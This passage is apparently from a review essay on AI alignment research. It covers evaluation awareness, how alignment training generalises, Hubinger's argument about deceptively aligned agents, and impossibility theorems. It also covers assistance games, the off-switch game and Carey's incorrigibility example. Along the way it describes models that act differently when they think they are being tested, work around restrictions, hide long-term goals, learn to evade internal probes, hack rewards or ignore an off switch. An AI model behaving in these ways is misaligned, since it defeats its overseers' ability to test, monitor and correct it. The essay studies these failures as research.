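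Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated what the test was for. For example, an agent that thinks a test rewards persistence might work around a restriction it would respect in real use.

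Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's true purpose raised success rates substantially, and stating a false purpose lowered them. This could also explain peralice's result, because the added line identified the test as a benchmark and also revealed that it measured behaviour. How often a model notices a test may therefore matter less than what it thinks the test measures. That fits the o3 experiments, in which the model's honesty varied with its beliefs about the grader.

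### How far good behaviour carries over

If training taught a model only which answers score well on certain tests, the improvement might disappear on other tests. Several groups have trained models to behave well in one setting and measured their behaviour in others.

The most encouraging result comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. They then used a language model to turn these descriptions into realistic conversations in twelve fields, including law, engineering and health, with criteria for judging each response. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the firmware of 620 working warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good response avoids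 updating the whole fleet and states the remaining risk plainly.

These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning. The comparison model received the same amount of computation and only standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained on these conversations scored 0.607 on average, and the comparison model scored 0.406. The researchers also used 53 evaluations that others had built independently, covering deception, cheating on tests, safety and health. The model trained on the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It had a statistically significant gain on 30 and a significant loss on three.

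The effect also extended from one field to another. A version whose 5% contained only health conversations improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code. Another version, with no health or science conversations, improved on health and mental health evaluations. The model with conversations from all fields was also harder to push into bad behaviour, either by using hostile prompts or by training it to give unsafe medical answers.

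Memorised answers don't easily explain this result. A general belief that graders reward honesty and caution explains it more easily, since all 53 evaluations also have graders. Resistance to harmful training is somewhat better evidence of a lasting disposition, though Jagadeesh and colleagues say they need more work to isolate its causes. Repeating the experiment with conflicting beliefs on both of their models would be a more direct test.

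OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. Midtraining takes place between a model's original training on text and its later reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose an aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose a misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

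| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | The aligned copy scored highest and the misaligned copy lowest |
| Conversations | The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on all but two evaluations |
| Tasks for agents | No significant difference between the three on average |

On one of the two exceptions, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the copy trained on documents about aligned AI. In conversations, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. This may be because the documents made alignment more prominent for the model without teaching it which side to take. The researchers tried only one kind of document and remain hopeful about others.

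Anthropic had more success with a different approach. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Although the models only gave advice in training, their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

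That last result is what one would expect if a model had learned little beyond the test, and it shows why developers need to keep some tests out of training. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together, these results suggest that how far good behaviour spreads depends heavily on the training data and can't be inferred from the score on the trained task.

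### Are the hard cases still ahead?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) accepts that most current models are fairly well aligned. He thinks this is weak evidence about later models because, like Leike, he believes developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. Once a model's work is too complex for people to judge, developers will have no reliable labels to train or test on.

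Hubinger applies the same reasoning to models that behave well for the wrong reasons. Researchers have already found such models, but these were easy to detect, for instance because they wrote their plans in their reasoning. More capable models may hide their aims better. He worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward acquiring resources and influence, so they may produce agents with long-term goals of their own. Such an agent has a reason to act as its developers wish during training so that it can keep its goals. It would then earn full reward, and training that judged only results would not select against those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%.

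He had estimated a 5–10% chance that training on text alone would produce a dangerous agent, but has since lowered it to 1–5% because models trained that way have continued to act as predictors of text.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post disagrees that we can learn little from present models about the hard part of the problem. The commenter argues that these models show intelligence needn't involve ruthless optimisation. Training on text gives models a benign starting point, the argument goes, and reinforcement learning selects only weakly for the traits Hubinger fears, so overcoming that start would take a great deal of reinforcement learning. The o3 experiments give some support to each side. Capabilities training shifted the model towards following its grader, but that falls far short of hiding a long-term goal.

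Hubinger's argument is strongest against tests that look only at outcomes. Developers can also intervene, as Højmark and colleagues did, or look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues describe two results from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Neither result shows a model's ultimate goals, but both provide information that the models' answers alone don't.

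Hubinger himself recommends this kind of work, arguing that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned in tests but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about doing so. He also recommends building models with a known hidden flaw so researchers can check whether their methods find it.

More varied tests can also help. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment evaluations. A good score on one is therefore little guide to scores on the others, and developers learn more by running many different evaluations than by repeating the same one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that search for failures.

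All this evidence becomes less useful if developers train against it. The commenter on Hubinger's post is excited about training models against probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the model may instead learn to avoid detection. A developer could use some probes in training and keep others only for checking, but the held-out probes would help only if they still worked on a model that had learned to evade the first set.

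## What the theorems rule out and what they leave open

Tests can't yet establish that a model shares its developers' aims, but the theorems don't prove that no model ever will share them. Critics mostly make one of four complaints: that the theorems concern rare worst cases, that they require perfection, that they would also rule out cooperation between people, or that they assume a machine that learns a fixed goal just by watching. Each complaint is right about some of the results and wrong about others.

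### Worst cases and free lunches

Machine learning has thrived despite a famous impossibility result from the 1990s, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer in each of three cases, and a learner has seen the answers in two of them. Of the eight possible rules, two fit what the learner has seen, and they disagree about the third case. If all eight rules are equally likely, every method of guessing the third answer is right half the time, including one that bets against any pattern.

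The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) sets out a version in which every learning algorithm makes each possible level of error in equally many possible situations. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready similarly proved that all algorithms that look for the highest or lowest point of a function perform the same when averaged over all possible functions. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), they stressed that they were making no claims about how well such algorithms work in practice.

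Real problems are not a random draw from all possible problems. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states that all search algorithms have the same average performance on a finite set of functions if and only if shuffling the outputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. A collection of maps of real hills fails this condition because shuffling the heights on a map produces noise, so some search methods will do better on the collection than others.

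Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that one kind of network can succeed on so many real problems because real datasets are highly compressible and neural networks favour simple answers. Random data are almost never compressible. The chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the data can reproduce them is less than one in 500,000. The researchers also turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs still learned well from them.

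They also measured the probability that GPT-3 models assigned to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which short formulas can generate. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula grew longer, and the 175-billion-parameter version assigned simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did. Even untrained networks with random weights favoured repetitive sequences. The objection about worst cases therefore succeeds for prediction, and scale seems to strengthen the useful bias toward simplicity.

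In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert defends the theorems as a reminder that an algorithm's success always depends on some assumption. Without such an assumption, choosing the candidate that does worst on held-out data works as well on average as choosing the one that does best.

The assumption matters more for goals than for predictions. Further data can correct a learner that makes bad weather forecasts because of a wrong bias, but a learner with the wrong bias about a person's goals may predict that person's behaviour perfectly forever. The cake-lover and the cake-hater choose the same meals and are about equally simple, so a bias that suits forecasting doesn't help to choose between them. In CoinRun, the networks' bias favoured running to the right over reaching the coin. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems in the No Free Lunch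 theorems from a trained model's failures on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. It is also hard to say in advance which goals are simple, and Carlsmith finds in *Scheming AIs* that arguments based on the simplicity of goals often leave the notion of simplicity vague.

Optimisation can also make rare cases common. Suppose one response in a million is worthless but gets the highest possible score from a reward model. Someone who samples a single response will almost never see it, but someone who samples a million and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 63% chance of getting such a response. An average over ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to what a strong search will find.

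The importance of a worst-case proof depends on how likely its bad cases are, both in the world and under the optimisation a developer plans to use. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges discusses an argument that no machine can hold a conversation better than chance, because even fifteen minutes of talk has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Nearly all of those are nonsense, and the sensible ones resemble one another, so a system doesn't have to learn each one separately. But some of the theorems need only ordinary bad cases, such as raters overlooking errors in long answers or people eating cake they wish they had refused.

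### How close is close enough

A commenter on *AI alignment why solving it is impossible* objects that everyone in the field already accepts that perfect alignment is impossible, and that the essay does not settle whether good-enough alignment is impossible too. Many of the theorems do concern exact success. Whether a small error in the goal has only small effects depends on where the error lies.

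Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learned reward function is within ε of the true one in every situation the system could reach. The policy that scores highest under the learned function may be scored up to ε too high, and the truly best policy up to ε too low. Choosing the highest-scoring policy therefore gives an average reward at most 2ε below the best possible. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02, however hard the system optimises.

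This guarantee does not hold if the error is small only on average. A reward model could be exactly right about 99% of the starting model's responses but give a score of 1 to the other 1%, which are worthless. Its average error would also be 0.01, yet a system optimized for the highest score may produce only the worthless responses.

Weaker optimisation restores part of the guarantee. Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so it multiplies the average error by at most n. If the average error is 0.01, the result of best-of-10 sampling can be at most 0.11 worse than the starting model: 0.10 for errors on the new responses and 0.01 for errors on the old ones. For best-of-100, the bound exceeds 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

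Predicting someone's behaviour closely is not enough either. The reward function with the hidden loan fits a person's choices perfectly, but it can still mislead a system that uses a different discount factor. An approximate goal is safe when its errors are small in every situation the system may reach, including those that only a strong optimiser would reach.

Approximation helps more with some of the other results. A rule for combining preferences can violate at least one of Arrow's conditions and still limit how much value people lose, and tests can show that failures are rare without proving that there are none. The acceptable error also varies by task. Nayebi compares making a sandwich, welding aircraft parts and running a nuclear power plant, and suggests that public policy should set how closely people and AI systems have to agree on each.

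### People face the same limits

People can't read one another's reward functions or prove that their colleagues are trustworthy, yet they cooperate. If a theorem implied that such cooperation was impossible, either the theorem or its interpretation would be wrong.

Some of the broader claims fail this test. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao rules out debate between AI systems as a safety method, arguing that complex reasoning requires networks that can approximate any function. The paper also calls interpretability research and AI-assisted alignment research self-defeating. If brains can learn equally complicated functions, the same argument would also apply to human safety researchers.

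Nayebi also calculates how many steps two agents with limited computing power could need to agree if they imitate perfect reasoners. The agents share the same initial beliefs and want at least even odds that their estimates of a single objective, on a scale from 0 to 1, will come within 0.5 of each other. The result is a number with about 26 billion digits, even though the task has only one possible state and so leaves them nothing to be uncertain about. It is an upper bound for this one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement has to be difficult.

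The theorem about inferring values still stands, because it does apply to people. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* uses clickbait as an example. Programmers who want to filter it out must pick examples, label doubtful cases and decide when the filter works. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't really want to see, so at each stage the programmers rely on their own assumptions about what other people want. According to the post, this mostly works because evolution gave people very similar assumptions. It may stop working when the filter is applied to new kinds of material, or when the users differ from the programmers.

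An AI system doesn't share that biology, but it may acquire many of the same assumptions from human writing. Nayebi similarly suggests that training on human data could bring a model's initial beliefs close to people's. If so, this difference between people and AI may shrink as models improve.

The difference in power may grow. A person who misunderstands a neighbour usually does limited damage, and the neighbour can complain, move away or go to court. One model can make the same mistake in millions of conversations at once, and a highly capable agent might be able to resist correction. People with unchecked power have often used it badly, so human cooperation is as much evidence that checks are valuable as that human goals are good. Nayebi adds that because people choose to build AI, they should hold it to a higher standard than they hold one another.

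### Systems that ask and accept correction

Many of the theorems describe a learner that receives data passively and then pursues whatever goal it has inferred. In an assistance game, the learner can ask questions, watch the human and respond. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game as one between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so it gains nothing by only looking helpful. The paper cites the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the robot would treat the instruction to clean as evidence about what its owner wants.

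*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the user knows whether the action is good and will switch the robot off if it is bad. But if the user makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting immediately.

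Even when the user never makes mistakes, a robot that only watches may be unable to identify the user's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what the robot can infer when every good action for one goal is also good for another. For example, someone with goal X must place the first block on the left, while someone with goal Y can place it on either side. If the two goals are equally likely initially, a block on the left raises the probability of X to only 67%. If both goals allowed either side, the robot would learn nothing from the block. A user who knows that the robot is watching can help by teaching. Someone with goal Y can place the block on the right, and once the robot expects this, it can infer goal X from a block on the left.

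Researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house but can't see the plan. It predicts what the person will do and which blocks belong in the house, then searches for useful actions. In 1,000 tests, a simulated person working alone finished about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair finished 80%, and the person needed 158 actions. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

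This shows that a huge number of possible goals needn't be an obstacle, but it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers supplied assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide: a model of how people build and a collection of houses they might want. Such assumptions are much easier to supply for Minecraft houses than for a person's life.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the supplied assumptions are wrong. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50, and the human knows which outcome would occur. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the system believes that the risky action gains either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says. In half of those cases the human loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5,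 which is more than the human can gain the rest of the time.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system acts on its own beliefs instead of obeying the human who presses it. If programmers make the system obey the switch unconditionally, the human can recommend the safe action and then press the switch. This earns 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But this protection fails if the faulty system can avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey's example suggests that correction shouldn't depend on the beliefs that may need correcting. It also supports Brcic and Yampolskiy's advice to keep people involved and make actions reversible.

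### Serving something other than preferences

An assistance game still treats the person's reward function as fixed, though unknown. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any goal a developer fixes in advance will stop fitting as a capable system changes the world around it. For example, developers might train an assistant to get consent before important actions. Over time, users may trust it enough to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but approval no longer means what it did when the developers wrote the rule. Spizzirri thinks fixed goals are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but that more autonomous systems should keep revising their values through interaction.

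Revising a system's goal in response to people is also risky, because the system can influence them. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), measuring only whether preferences are satisfied doesn't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by changing what they want. An open-ended goal therefore needs a standard for which changes are legitimate, and approval from people the system has influenced isn't enough to set that standard.

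In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. They would align each system with standards that suit its role, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. In their view, RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it. They accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty, helps people make hard choices without deciding for them, and considers other people.

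Even an assistant that only follows instructions can have a bad incentive. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for planning a holiday and 6 for reviewing a contract, and it maximises its total reward over time. It then gains by steering the user towards asking for holiday plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system preferences only between courses of action under the same sequence of instructions, so that it has no reason to prefer one sequence to another. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

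This approach avoids some of the difficulty that Arrow's theorem raises. A rule against helping users harm others doesn't require a ranking of every possible outcome, and people who disagree can use different systems where those systems have little effect on third parties. But people still have to choose shared rules, and majority votes between pairs of three versions of a rule can form a cycle in which each version loses to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on principles should be much easier than agreeing on a ranking of all consequences.

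Most of the learning problems remain when the target changes from preferences to standards. If most raters fail to notice a form of discrimination, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn, a system that learns from their judgements of harm will fail to detect it too. A standard learned from examples can generalise wrongly, just as a preference can, and a good assistant still has to learn what each user wants. The new target is more modest and probably easier to learn, but the data still don't uniquely determine it.

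### What each result asks for

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recommends reading impossibility results as design specifications. Arrow's theorem, for instance, became a guide to which condition a voting system should relax. The paper accepts that results whose only lesson is to avoid a problem entirely would count against this approach. Most of the alignment theorems suggest something to change, though some show only that developers need an extra assumption, without identifying which one.

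| Family of results | What the proof shows | Key assumption | What more scale changes | What else would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Free Lunch | All learners do equally well on average | Every problem is equally likely | Larger models may suit real data better | Knowledge of the problem's structure | Little for prediction; the right bias for goals is unknown |
| Values from behaviour | Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner | Nothing is known about how people choose | Models learn more of how people interpret one another | Assumptions about people's mistakes | Deciding what counts as a mistake |
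| Identifying a reward function | Several reward functions fit the same data | The data are all of one kind | Less random error, but the same ambiguity | New environments and different questions | Errors when conditions change |
| Generalisation from training | Several goals can earn full reward in training | The situations that separate them are missing | Broader pretraining may separate some | Examples that break correlations; stress tests | Correlations that nobody thinks to break |
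| Arrow's theorem | No ranking rule has all the desired properties | Any combination of rankings is possible, and only rankings count | Nothing for fixed options, but better models can propose new ones | Strength of preference; separate models | Choosing whose wishes prevail |
| Reward models for mixed groups | One score per response can overrule a majority and lose value | Comparisons are anonymous | Removes errors from overly rigid reward models | Several linked answers from each person; personalisation | Real conflicts between users |
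| Optimising a proxy | Almost any proxy can rise while true reward falls | The proxy is fixed and the policy can vary freely | Better proxies, but also stronger optimisation | Limits on optimisation; regular updates | Errors that raters make consistently |
| Limited feedback | Learning takes at least a stated amount of feedback | The budget is fixed and the case is the least favourable | More feedback reduces the error | Questions aimed at hard cases | Cost, and feedback that points the wrong way |
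| Verification | No program correctly checks every other program | The checker must always answer | Larger networks are harder to check, but better models can write more proofs | Systems designed for proof; limits on their actions | Requirements that nobody can state exactly |

Spizzirri argues that such remedies undermine one another when the goal is fixed. For example, giving a system several objectives allows for conflicting values, but someone must then decide how to weigh them, and behaviour can't determine the weights. This is a real difficulty, though Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that no combination of remedies could work. Some remedies also help with several problems. A system that can make only small, reversible changes does less harm whether it has misread a user, learned the wrong goal or found a flaw in its reward model. It can also do less good, so developers have a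 reason to loosen those limits as systems become more capable.
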